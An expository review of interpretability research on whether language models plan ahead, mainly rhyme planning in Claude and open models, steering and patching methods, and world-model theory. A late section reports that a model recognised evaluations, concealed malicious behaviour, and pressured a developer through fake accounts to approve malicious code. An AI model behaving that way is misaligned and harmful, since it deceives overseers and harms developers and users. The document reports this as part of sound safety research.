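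*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) sets a stricter standard, close to Hanna and Ameisen's. It classes a feature that encodes a later token as improvisation if the feature has an effect only just before that token. It also excludes tokens that already appear in the prompt, since the model might be copying them.

Researchers could turn Dong's story task into such a test. Before the model writes its first word, they would replace its representation of an owl with that of a rabbit, leaving the prompt unchanged and making no further edits. If a rabbit then appeared in the story, the early representation would have influenced the later word. This would count as planning only if the edit also changed the words before "rabbit" in a way that made a rabbit more likely, perhaps from a rustle in the branches to a rustle in the grass. A random edit of the same size should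 have neither effect.

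## Does a language model choose a rhyme before it writes the line?

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on rhyming verse in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model the company released in October 2024. They asked it for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Choosing the most probable token at each step, the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

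Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The couplet alone doesn't show when the model settled on "rabbit", because it could have written the line as far as "starving" and only then picked a word that rhymes with "grab it" and names something that can starve. The researchers had set out to show that the model didn't plan, and they expected to find one path for sense and another for rhyme, meeting at the last word.

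### Tracing a word back to its causes

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which uses a cross-layer transcoder. Each of the transcoder's sparse features reads from one layer and can help reconstruct the perceptron outputs of that layer and all later ones. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Replacing the perceptron blocks with these features gives a *replacement model*, which approximates the original but computes with units that people can try to label.

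To study one prompt, the researchers add error terms that make up the difference between the two models, so that the replacement gives exactly the original output. They also fix the attention weights at their values from the original run. The input to each feature is then a simple sum:

*input to a feature = Σ (activation of an earlier feature × its weight to this one) + contributions from the prompt's tokens and the error terms*

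If a feature for a rhyme sound has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to the "rabbit" feature, it contributes 2 to that feature. An *attribution graph* shows these contributions as arrows leading from the prompt to the output. The full graph is too big to read, so the researchers keep only the most influential nodes, usually about a tenth of them, and group similar features by hand.

These graphs leave out much of the model's computation. In an 18-layer research model, the replacement model without error terms predicted the same next token as the original only 50% of the time, on prompts where the original was right but not very confident. In a representative graph for that model, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt through features, and the other 39% came from error terms, which nobody can interpret. The figures for Claude 3.5 Haiku may differ. The graphs also treat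 attention patterns as fixed, so they can show that information moved from the line break to the end of the next line, but not why an attention head attended to the line break.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried and that they published the successes. They therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis to test on the original model.

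### Changing the planned word

The graph for "rabbit" starts from the word "it" at the end of the first line. Features active there activate features for words that rhyme with "it", which in turn activate the features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, which Lindsey and colleagues call the *planning site*. These then promote "rabbit" at the end of the second line. The features at the planning site seem to be the same ones that are active when the model reads those words, but neither word had appeared in the prompt.

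To test this account, the researchers kept the second line as far as "starving" and changed features only at the line break. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these probabilities for what came next:

| Change at the line break | Most probable endings |
|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | crab, it 7%; rat 6%; bandit 3% |
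| Suppress both and inject "green" | green 17%, gremlin green 14%, rat's green 10% |
| Suppress the rhyme sound | jaguar 35%, cobra 21%, lamb 5% |
| Replace the rhyme sound with "ee" | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% |

The last two rows are hard to explain as general damage to the model. Without the rhyme sound, the model still chose animals that could be starving, but they no longer rhymed. With a new sound, it chose animals that rhymed with that instead. In the "green" row, the model sometimes inserted a noun so that a line that already contained "a starving" could end in "green".

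But the researchers used very strong edits, suppressing a feature by setting it to minus ten or minus fifteen times its original activation. Setting it to zero would have removed the plan, while a large negative value also pushes the model away from the word. The jump from 19% to 95% for "habit" is therefore good evidence that the line break influences the ending, but a poor measure of how much the unedited model relies on it.

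The researchers also tried the edit at other tokens, one at a time, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting "green". It had an effect only at the line break. The two suppressed features are active only there, so suppressing them elsewhere does nothing, and only the injection of "green" is informative. Even that result may make the plan look more localised than it is. Ameisen and colleagues kept attention weights fixed during their own interventions. If the poem experiment did the same, an attention head that gave a token no weight in the original run couldn't have passed on a plan injected there.

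### Writing towards the rhyme

All of this could also be true of a model that stores a rhyme early but uses it only for the last word. The researchers therefore made a second graph, for the word "like" in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features at the line break were also active in this graph and promoted features for comparisons such as "like a". This makes sense because hunger can be compared to a rabbit but can't literally be one. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model dropped the comparison and wrote towards "a powerful habit", which doesn't need "like" because hunger can be a habit.

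This result meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for latent planning, which probes alone can't test.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this beyond the carrot couplet by injecting the features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", which the model normally followed with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "rabbit" injected, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". The new line is grammatical and suits the scene, but it no longer rhymes.

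One of the lines the researchers list as a success ends in "hare". Either they counted near-synonyms or the example is not from the sample they scored. The ending may also mean that the feature represents the animal more than the exact word.

The researchers chose these words, so the 70% doesn't measure how often the model chooses one itself. On that question, they report only that they found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may have improvised, or it may have planned a word for which the transcoder had no feature.

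### Are two candidates a search?

Lindsey and colleagues see the two active candidates as a sign that the model considers alternatives and doesn't just predict its own output. The couplet goes further than the look-ahead along a single line of play that Jenner and colleagues claimed for chess, because the model represents two possible endings at once and each favours different wording before it.

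Search would also require the model to compare how the "rabbit" line and the "habit" line would each read, then prefer the better one. The experiment doesn't show that the model does this. "Rabbit" may rank above "habit" simply because the first line mentions a carrot. Any language model gives probabilities to several next words at once, and the features at the line break could be a similar ranking for a later word. Without such a comparison, the couplet doesn't meet Bush's definition of planning either.

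One possible test is to tell the model not to use comparisons, which would make it harder to write a line ending in "rabbit" but no harder to write one ending in "habit". If the "rabbit" feature then became weaker at the line break, the model would probably be taking into account what each ending requires of the line, though a learned association between comparisons and animals might also weaken the feature.

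The plan is also very small. It is a single word, seven words ahead, and the graphs contain no outline of the line that leads to it. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model with a fixed number of features can't have one for every complex plan. Larger plans would have to combine features, and the researchers don't know how.

The same paper describes one other case of working backwards, in arithmetic. When a user suggested an answer to a hard problem, the model made up an intermediate result that would lead to it. Because the user supplied the answer, this case shows that the model can write towards a goal, but not that it can choose one itself.

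### The same couplet in a newer model

Anthropic has since returned to the carrot couplet with a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the model to describe a list of activations in words, and another to rebuild the activations from the description. The description of the activations at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times.

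This alone is weak evidence of a plan. The describing model is also a language model, and the researchers warn that it could infer things the activations don't contain. "Rabbit" is easy to guess from the carrot and the rhyme.

They therefore edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt the activations from both versions and used the difference to steer the model at the line break:

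*new activations = old activations + α × (length of the old activations) × (direction of the difference)*

Once α reached 0.5, making the edit half as long as the activations, the model stopped writing "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in about equal numbers. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the output was garbled.

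Replacing the activations at the line break, instead of adding to them, had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement reliably produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku when made at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. The researchers suggest that Opus 4.6 may hold the plan in a different layer or spread it over several tokens, or that the rebuilt activations are too inaccurate. The evidence from Opus 4.6 therefore supports an early influence on the rhyme, but not a single planning site like Haiku's. Opus 4.6 may also have seen the couplet in training, because Anthropic published it in March 2025.

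### A soldier instead of a rabbit

A new couplet avoids that last problem. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night". The model completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight".

Researchers read the model's activations with the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. For each word in the vocabulary, the lens finds a direction in the activations that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to write that word immediately or later. At the start of the second line, the lens already showed "fight". The researchers then measured how strongly the activations pointed towards "fight" and "light", and swapped the two values. The model now wrote "morning" instead of "coming" and finished the line with "light".

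This edit is less crude than suppressing a feature at ten times its strength, and both endings rhyme. But it shows an influence over a shorter distance, because the only earlier word that changed is the one just before the rhyme. The researchers also made the exchange at every token, so the experiment can't show whether a plan formed at the start of the line would have been enough.

A broader experiment in the same work removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5 then wrote much worse sonnets than the smaller Haiku 4.5 does without intervention, but it could still classify sentiment and pick the odd word out of a list. Writing verse therefore seems to depend on words that the model represents but isn't about to write. These may include planned rhymes, but the edit also removed words for themes and anything else the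 model was using. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, accepts the main claims and predicts that the lens will be a useful but limited tool.

The three Claude models differ in size and generation, and the three studies used different methods, so the early rhyme is unlikely to be an artefact of one kind of feature. However, the two later studies each describe a single couplet, and all three studies come from the company that makes the models. Outside researchers can't repeat the interventions without the weights, but they can run similar experiments on open models. Hanna and Ameisen found that even large open models seldom plan far ahead in a couplet, though they often identify the rhyme early.

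## How common is such planning across language models?

Researchers who tested open models disagree sharply about how common planning is. Maar and colleagues concluded that all 23 of their models plan, including those with only a billion weights. Ma and Rui found that only one of their 14 models relies on rhyme information at the line break, where Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to hold its planned word. The two teams tested many of the same models, so much of the disagreement must come from what they changed inside the models and what they counted as planning.

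| Study | Models | Tasks | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3, 1 to 32 billion weights | Couplets, short questions | Steering at one token |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion weights | Choice of article or verb, couplets | Suppressing or boosting sparse features |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, 0.6 to 70 billion weights | Couplets | Patching at one token |
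| *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* | Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | One couplet, 60 programming tasks | Subtracting sparse features |

### Steering 23 models towards a new rhyme

Maar and colleagues chose ten families of rhyming words and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 lines per family to calculate steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. For each of 20 pairs of families, they steered a model from one family towards the other and had it write 50 second lines for every test line. They applied the steering at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and used whichever token and layer worked best.

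Models steered toward a new rhyme produced it about as often as they normally produce the right one. The exceptions were the versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B without chat training, which rhyme poorly.

To find out whether steering also affected the words before the rhyme, the researchers compared the model's predictions at each token of the second line with and without the edit:

*divergence = Σ p(word) × ln( p(word) / q(word) )*

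Here *p* is the probability without steering and *q* the probability with it. A token counted as strongly affected if the divergence was above 1. The divergence is 0.34 if steering turns a 70–30 split between two words into 30–70, and 1.76 if it turns 90–10 into 10–90. Larger models and chat models tended to have more affected tokens.

The regeneration test checks whether the new wording leads up to the rhyme. For example, Gemma 2 9B rhymed "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The test then removed the first line and the word "trick", and the model had to supply the last word again. Every model produced a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as well as ordinary lines led to the original one.

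This is fairly good evidence of backward planning, but some of the effect could come from the subject of the poem. First lines that end in "night" or "light" are probably more often about darkness than other lines are, and a second line about darkness will tend to end in the same words. A steering vector averaged over such lines may therefore encode the subject as well as the rhyme sound.

Steering controlled single words less well than rhyme sounds. When the researchers steered towards "light" or "night", which rhyme, the word's probability changed by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. Most of these models may therefore hold only the sound ahead of time and choose the word later, unlike Haiku, which held the word "rabbit" itself.

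### A noun that fixes the article before it

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning over a much shorter distance, using sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is", where the upcoming noun determines whether the next word should be "a" or "an". Of their 458 examples, 105 call for "an". The two smallest Qwen3 models always wrote "a", which is the more common article and so usually right. Larger models did better on the "an" cases, and Qwen3-14B got more than 80% of them right.

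In Qwen3-14B, features for accountancy are active at the word "is". They activate features that promote "accountant", which in turn activate features that promote "an". When researchers boosted the accountancy features while holding all other features fixed, the effect on "an" was much weaker than when the others could respond. Most of the influence must therefore pass through the features in between, rather than directly from the accountancy features to the score of "an".

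The smaller models could often produce the right answer but didn't use it in time to choose the correct word before it. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", they could produce "are 1 dog", with the right number and the wrong verb. In the 4B and 8B models, many planning features were active when the model correctly chose "an", and far fewer when it failed. Larger models therefore seem to do better partly because they activate the noun early enough to affect the article.

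The ability carries over unevenly to other languages. In Spanish, no Qwen3 model chose the feminine article "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it, and the researchers found few planning features. Chinese nouns take measure words, like "head" in "four head of cattle". Swapping planning features between ten Chinese sentences produced the expected measure word in 20% to 52% of cases, depending on the model, and larger models generally did better.

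Maar and colleagues ran a similar test with pairs of nouns such as "elephant" and "whale". Steering at the end of a question shifted the choice between "a" and "an" in the right direction in all 23 models. This is compatible with Qwen3's slow improvement, because Maar and colleagues counted even small shifts, while Hanna and Ameisen measured whether a model chooses the rarer article without steering.

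The steering result is also weaker evidence of planning. A vector that separates elephant questions from whale questions may directly encode the difference between "an" and "a", rather than changing the article by way of the noun. The researchers checked this on a verb task with Gemma 3 27B. After a question about 7 keys of which 4 were lost, steering made the model write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they supplied "is" instead of steering, the model never wrote "1". The vector must therefore have carried the number as well as the verb, at least on this prompt.

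### Late rhymes in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning over a whole line of verse. They gave the Qwen3 models 985 first lines, and Qwen3-14B rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

The larger models show little sign of a plan when they begin the second line. Towards the end of the line, features for "near the end of a line" become active and cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line, where they retrieve features for its sound. Boosting these "near the end" features early in the line made most of the models rhyme more than two tokens too soon. This is consistent with improvisation, in which a model writes freely and retrieves the required sound only when the line is about to end.

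The researchers then suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and boosted those from another couplet. Qwen3-14B used the new sound about 40% of the time, and the words before it also changed. To test whether those words helped set up the new rhyme, they removed the last word from both the ordinary and the steered second lines and had the model complete each with the steering still on. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the researchers concluded that there was little backward planning.

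Maar and colleagues had found the opposite for Qwen3 models, also by regenerating the last word. The most likely explanation is that they removed both the first line and the steering, so only the lead-in could favour the rhyme and even a slight effect would show. Hanna and Ameisen kept both, which already pushed their models strongly towards the new rhyme, so the lead-in could add little. Both results make sense if Qwen3's lead-ins favour the coming rhyme only slightly.

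Hanna and Ameisen did see signs of planning over a few words. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word such as "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". They also boosted such features while the models continued children's stories. Some continuations changed to suit the word, as in "had a recurring dream". But even in Qwen3-14B, only about 10% of continuations were coherent, contained the word and prepared for it.

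### A shift to the line break in Gemma-3-27B

Ma and Rui first trained probes to predict the rhyme word of the second line. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break clearly outperformed probes at the next token. In Gemma 3, this gap grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion weights to 38 at 27 billion. Most larger models therefore seemed good candidates for planning at the line break.

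Patching gave different results. Ma and Rui used five pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". While a model continued from one first line, they replaced its activations at a single token with those from the other first line. The table shows how often the model's second line rhymed with that other line's last word when they replaced the activations in all layers at once.

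| Model | Replacement at the last word | Replacement at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Replacing one layer at a time shows where the information moves from the last word to the line break. In the early layers of Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, replacements at the last word work well, but their effect drops sharply around layer 30. At about the same depth, replacements at the line break start to work, and they peak at 63% in layer 33.

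By then, attention heads have copied the sound from the last word to the line break, and the model mainly uses that copy when it writes the second line. A change to the last word is copied only if it is made before this happens. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five heads in layers 28 and 30. Replacing only what these heads carry from the last word to the line break redirected 57% of the rhymes, while doing the same with random sets of heads had no effect.

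In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, only the last word had a substantial effect on the rhyme at any layer. Probes can read rhyme information from these models' line breaks, but the models do not depend on it. They may still use it a little, because the last word can still supply the rhyme when researchers change the line break. Even Gemma-3-27B has such a backup. Maar and colleagues found that it could still rhyme with attention to either token blocked, but not with both blocked.

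Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so their experiment doesn't show that Gemma-3-27B writes towards it. Maar and colleagues found evidence that it does, since steering the model at the line break changed the lead-in to the rhyme about as much as steering at the last word. Together, the two studies make Gemma-3-27B the best open counterpart to Haiku. The only other model that Maar and colleagues could steer well at the line break was Gemma 2 9B.

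### One couplet, two tests

In one of Ma and Rui's prompts, the first line is "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the second begins "and hoped that". A natural ending is "dawn would end the night". Steering and patching can both push the model towards a rhyme with "fear" instead, but they can give conflicting results for the same model, even at the same token.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model stores the rhyme at the line break as a number, −1 for the sound of "fright" and +1 for "fear". The model adds this number to a direct reading of the last word, which contributes −1.5 for "fright". If the total is positive, the model produces a rhyme with "fear".

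| Test at the line break | Stored value | Total with the last word | Rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | −1 | −2.5 | "night" |
| Patching from the "fear" run | +1 | −0.5 | "night" |
| Steering by 1.5 times the difference | −1 + 1.5 × 2 = +2 | +0.5 | "appear" |

Steering shows that the model can use rhyme information inserted at the line break. Patching inserts only what the model itself would have stored there, which in this case isn't enough to change the rhyme. A researcher who relied on steering would therefore report a planning site that the patching results don't support.

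Ma and Rui tried both steering and patching on their three largest models, and the two methods agreed. At the line break, steering redirected 85% to 95% of Gemma-3-27B's rhymes in the best layers, more than patching did, but neither method worked on Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Some agreement is to be expected, because the steering vector is an average difference between the model's own activations at that token. If the model stores nothing useful there, the vector contains nothing useful either.

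The verdict on Qwen3-32B reverses depending on which token is patched. Patching "fright" itself made up to 90% of the model's second lines rhyme with "fear", and one patched line in the study reads "and hoped that someone would appear". Maar and colleagues count an effect at the last word as forward planning, while Ma and Rui take it to show that the model looks back at the rhyme word throughout the second line.

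Ma and Rui's interpretation seems safer. Changing the last word's activations in an early layer is close to changing the word in the text, and that would affect the output of any model that can rhyme, even one that chose the rhyming word only at the end of the line. The line break has no sound of its own, so the model must have computed and stored any rhyme information found there. Maar and colleagues' stronger evidence is the regeneration test, which doesn't depend on where the rhyme is stored.

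### Steering just before the word

Researchers can also steer with features that the model had not activated. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to repeat the Haiku experiment on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. "Prolepsis" is the paper's term for when a model commits to an answer early, attention heads carry the commitment forward, and no later layer corrects it.

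In one poem, the third line ends in "about" and the fourth breaks off just before its last word. Jacopin suppressed features for "-out" rhymes and injected a feature for "around", making this edit at each token in turn. The probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 except when the edit was made at the last token of the prompt, where it rose to 0.46.

The effect peaks at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme. An edit there can make the model output the word directly, with no line left to plan. The peak is sharp and at a single token, as in Haiku, but a corrected version of the paper from July 2026 acknowledges that the site is different from Haiku's and that the line break has no effect in these models.

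The paper also suggests that planning needs more than 16 layers, because rhyme words persist to the output in Gemma, which has 26 layers, but fade out in Llama, which has 16. This is a guess based on only two models that differ in many other ways, and the paper's corrected version calls it a hypothesis. Depth alone is clearly not enough for planning at the line break, since Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and shows no sign of it.

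Jacopin (2026) followed up in *Planning or Improvisation?* with four models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. Even randomly chosen features had their largest effect at the last token, though the effect was far smaller, so a peak at that position is weak evidence of planning. The features used for steering were also inactive at that token in normal runs. Their strong effects show what the models do with inserted information, but not that the models had stored a plan.

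The follow-up also tested interventions at the line break while the models wrote the whole last line. In one set of 720 lines, the injected word appeared as the first word 703 times, and the rhyme stayed as it was. Replacing all activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin describes this as a boundary on the Haiku result, not a refutation, which seems right for models this small.

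### Planning on some tasks, improvising on others

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* tests each prediction separately for planning. A feature counts as a plan if it promotes a later token and if subtracting the feature changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output.

The researchers gave the chat version of Gemma 2 2B the carrot couplet from the Haiku study. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes. No feature passed the test, and the features for "habit" mattered only at the last step, which counts as improvisation. A model can therefore succeed at this task without planning, even though Haiku plans on it.

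They then took 60 beginners' programming problems that the model solves and classed 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, giving the other 36 neither label. In one of the planning cases, the model has to sort pairs by their second element, which in Python means writing "x[1]" near the end of the command. A feature for "1" was already active eight tokens earlier, when the model chose a comma. Without that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

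Some of these cases are less convincing. In another problem, the supposed plan for a "2" in a formula begins in the model's first layer, at the word "find" in the task description. At that point, the model has hardly combined the words of the task, let alone worked out a formula. Subtracting the feature made the model write a different program, which happened not to contain that "2", but disrupting almost anything the program depends on could have the same result. The researchers also acknowledge that some features that passed their test promote mostly unrelated tokens.

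The version of the model without chat training solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning ones. In one failure it had two competing plans, and suppressing the wrong one made it produce the correct formula. The researchers concluded that chat training refines planning that already exists. However, the planning problems may have been harder, and the researchers had selected only problems that the chat version could solve.

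### How far ahead the plans reach

The studies agree that information from the end of the first line affects the rhyme, and that planning usually gets stronger as models within a family get larger. The location of that information varies between models. At least for Qwen3, the conclusion about whether the lead-in prepares for the rhyme depends partly on the test used.

These studies also found that the plans are short. The noun that determines an article comes one word after it. In Qwen3-14B's couplets, the best candidates for plans cover phrases like "in the night". In the four Gemma 2 9B couplets that Maar and colleagues studied in detail, steering replaced the last two to five words, for example changing "every trick" to "sun and rain". Two attention heads accounted for most of that effect. They attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually influenced the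 wording only near the end of the second line.

Steering can also affect earlier words. In one of Gemma 3 27B's lines, it changed the most likely word right after the opening "Now", but nobody has shown that this change made the rhyme easier to reach. The programming example covers eight tokens, and Haiku's "rabbit" was seven words away. No intervention on an open model has demonstrated a plan extending beyond the current line of verse or code. Probes on written-out reasoning also suggest a short range, which *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) calls a "myopic planning horizon".

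All of these models are smaller than the strongest ones of 2026, and the trends with size are too uneven to extend confidently. Gemma 3 abruptly begins to use the line break between its 12B and 27B versions, while Llama 3 shows no such use even at 70 billion weights. These rhyme experiments did not include newer open models, such as the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 that Jung and colleagues used for stories. Ma and Rui's patching test would be an easy first experiment to run on them, since it needs only a few pairs of first lines and no trained features.

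## What can looking inside show that behaviour cannot?

Researchers can often make a good case that a network plans without examining its activations. An agent that solves Sokoban levels it has never seen can't be recalling their solutions, and if it solves more of them after standing still for a few steps, it must have computed something useful in that time. Behavioural tests are also easier to run, since outside researchers can't access the activations of the strongest language models.

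### A theorem about capable agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) formalise part of this reasoning in *General agents contain world models*. They prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must encode a predictive model of its environment, and they show how to recover that model from the agent's choices alone. The model consists of transition probabilities, the chances that a particular action in a particular state leads to each possible next state.

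The proof uses goals that the agent can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. In a simplified example, a button opens a door 70% of the time. The agent has to press it 100 times, and its first action commits it to the door opening either more than *r* times or at most *r* times. A competent agent will choose "more" if *r* is 50 and "at most" if *r* is 90. Researchers can raise *r* step by step, note where the choice switches, and conclude that the probability is about 70%.

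An agent counts as competent if, for every goal made up of at most *n* successive subgoals,

*chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success*

where δ is the agent's failure rate. The error in a recovered probability *P* is then at most

*√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )*

For an event with a probability of 50% and an agent with no avoidable failures, the error is at most 10 percentage points at *n* = 51 and 5 points at *n* = 201. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If *P* is 1% and *n* is 51, the error can be about 2 points, twice the probability, so a very capable agent may still know little about unlikely events.

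The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, that the agent sees the current state in full, and that it can reach any state from any other. Sokoban and chess violate the last assumption, because a box pushed into a corner stays there and a captured piece never returns. The networks that play them also pursue only one kind of goal. Language models accept many goals, but they usually see only part of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly observed and random settings, and to agents with a narrower range of abilities.

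Success on every goal is a strong requirement too, but it may matter less in practice. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, but the researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error.

They also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action doesn't need such a model. Even if it acts perfectly, its choices may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

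The theorem doesn't show whether an agent plans when it acts. Suppose somebody runs a planning program in advance and stores the best action for every state and goal in a table. The theorem applies to the table, and researchers could recover the transition probabilities from its entries. But the table predicts nothing when someone consults it, so it doesn't plan by Bush's definition. Richens and colleagues likewise claim only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A network trained to copy a search program, as Leela was, could also have learned the results of planning done outside it.

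### Mistakes in both directions

Researchers who judge a network only by its behaviour can see search where there is none. The maze network solves larger mazes and does better with extra computation, yet it seems only to fill in dead ends. Researchers can also miss a calculation because the system doesn't act on it. For example, Leela can rank a winning sacrifice first in an earlier layer, then favour another move in its last layers.

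Better behavioural tests can correct the first mistake, as mazes with loops did for the maze network. Leela's overridden solutions are harder to detect this way, because a network that never found the sacrifice could play the same quiet move. Richens and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their method. If an agent has learned a good model but plans badly with it, its choices will look like those of an agent without one, though a probe might still find the model.

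### When a model recognises a test

Unlike a chess network, a language model often has a way to tell whether it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, presents its findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs in one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

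Good behaviour in a test like this is hard to interpret, because the model might behave differently if it didn't suspect a test. In one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 put pressure on a real developer through fake accounts, so that the developer would approve code that was malicious. AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree on whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being evaluated.

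Bad behaviour is easier to interpret than good behaviour, because test awareness weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

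A model may also recognise that it is being tested without saying so, and its activations can help show this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such recognition in Claude Opus 4.6 with natural language autoencoders, the method that described the planned "rabbit" in words. They used it to describe the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript, and flagged the transcript if any description showed awareness of a test. They flagged test transcripts more often than ordinary ones, and less often after making the test scenarios more realistic. Both results held in transcripts where the model wrote almost nothing about being tested.

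The method flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. False alarms could have made this number much higher, because the method takes 50 readings per transcript. If each reading had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the method would flag about 40% of transcripts in which the model had no such awareness.

Detecting a model's awareness that it is being tested is easier than measuring how that awareness affects its behaviour. In a later audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review each transcript and a judge score it from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 meant that the readings from these tools connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 36%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation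 awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

One way to find out whether a model behaves well because it recognises a test is to remove that recognition and see what the model does. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers report that removing representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional" can bring out malicious behaviour that a model had concealed. A purely behavioural test can't compare the model with and without these representations. But the edit might affect other judgements too, so a change in behaviour doesn't prove that the model had been behaving well because of the test.

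### What the inside evidence depends on

The experiments inside networks had advantages that researchers wouldn't have when looking for an unknown plan. To train a probe, researchers had to guess what form a plan would take. Bush and colleagues guessed well for Sokoban, but if they had stopped after their first attempt in Mini PacMan, they would have seen almost no sign of planning. A failed probe is therefore evidence only against the format it was trained to detect.

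Many of the experiments also required researchers to know the right answer. Jenner and colleagues could look for Leela's third move only because the puzzles came with solutions. They also chose puzzles likely to need look-ahead, so the results show that Leela can look ahead but not how often it does.

The most complete explanations come from small networks, or from networks such as the Sokoban agent, whose activations are laid out like the board. A language model's activations have no such layout to help researchers find where a future step is represented.

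Interventions don't fully solve these problems. Steering and patching can give different answers for the same network, and both require researchers to decide what to insert. Researchers show that a network uses an internal model by changing the supposed model and checking that the behaviour changes to match. Richens and colleagues argue that the behaviour will match only if the network responds competently, and that assuming this competence comes close to assuming the model in the first place. This objection is weaker for the Sokoban experiments, because researchers tested whether the agent responded. But it is a good reason not to conclude that a network has no model just because it ignored an edit.

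### Descriptions without a list of answers

Natural language autoencoders remove the need to guess the form of a plan. Training rewards the describing copy and the rebuilding copy for raising

*share recovered = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)*

The finished versions recovered between 0.6 and 0.8. No researcher has to supply a list of concepts or mark the correct next step.

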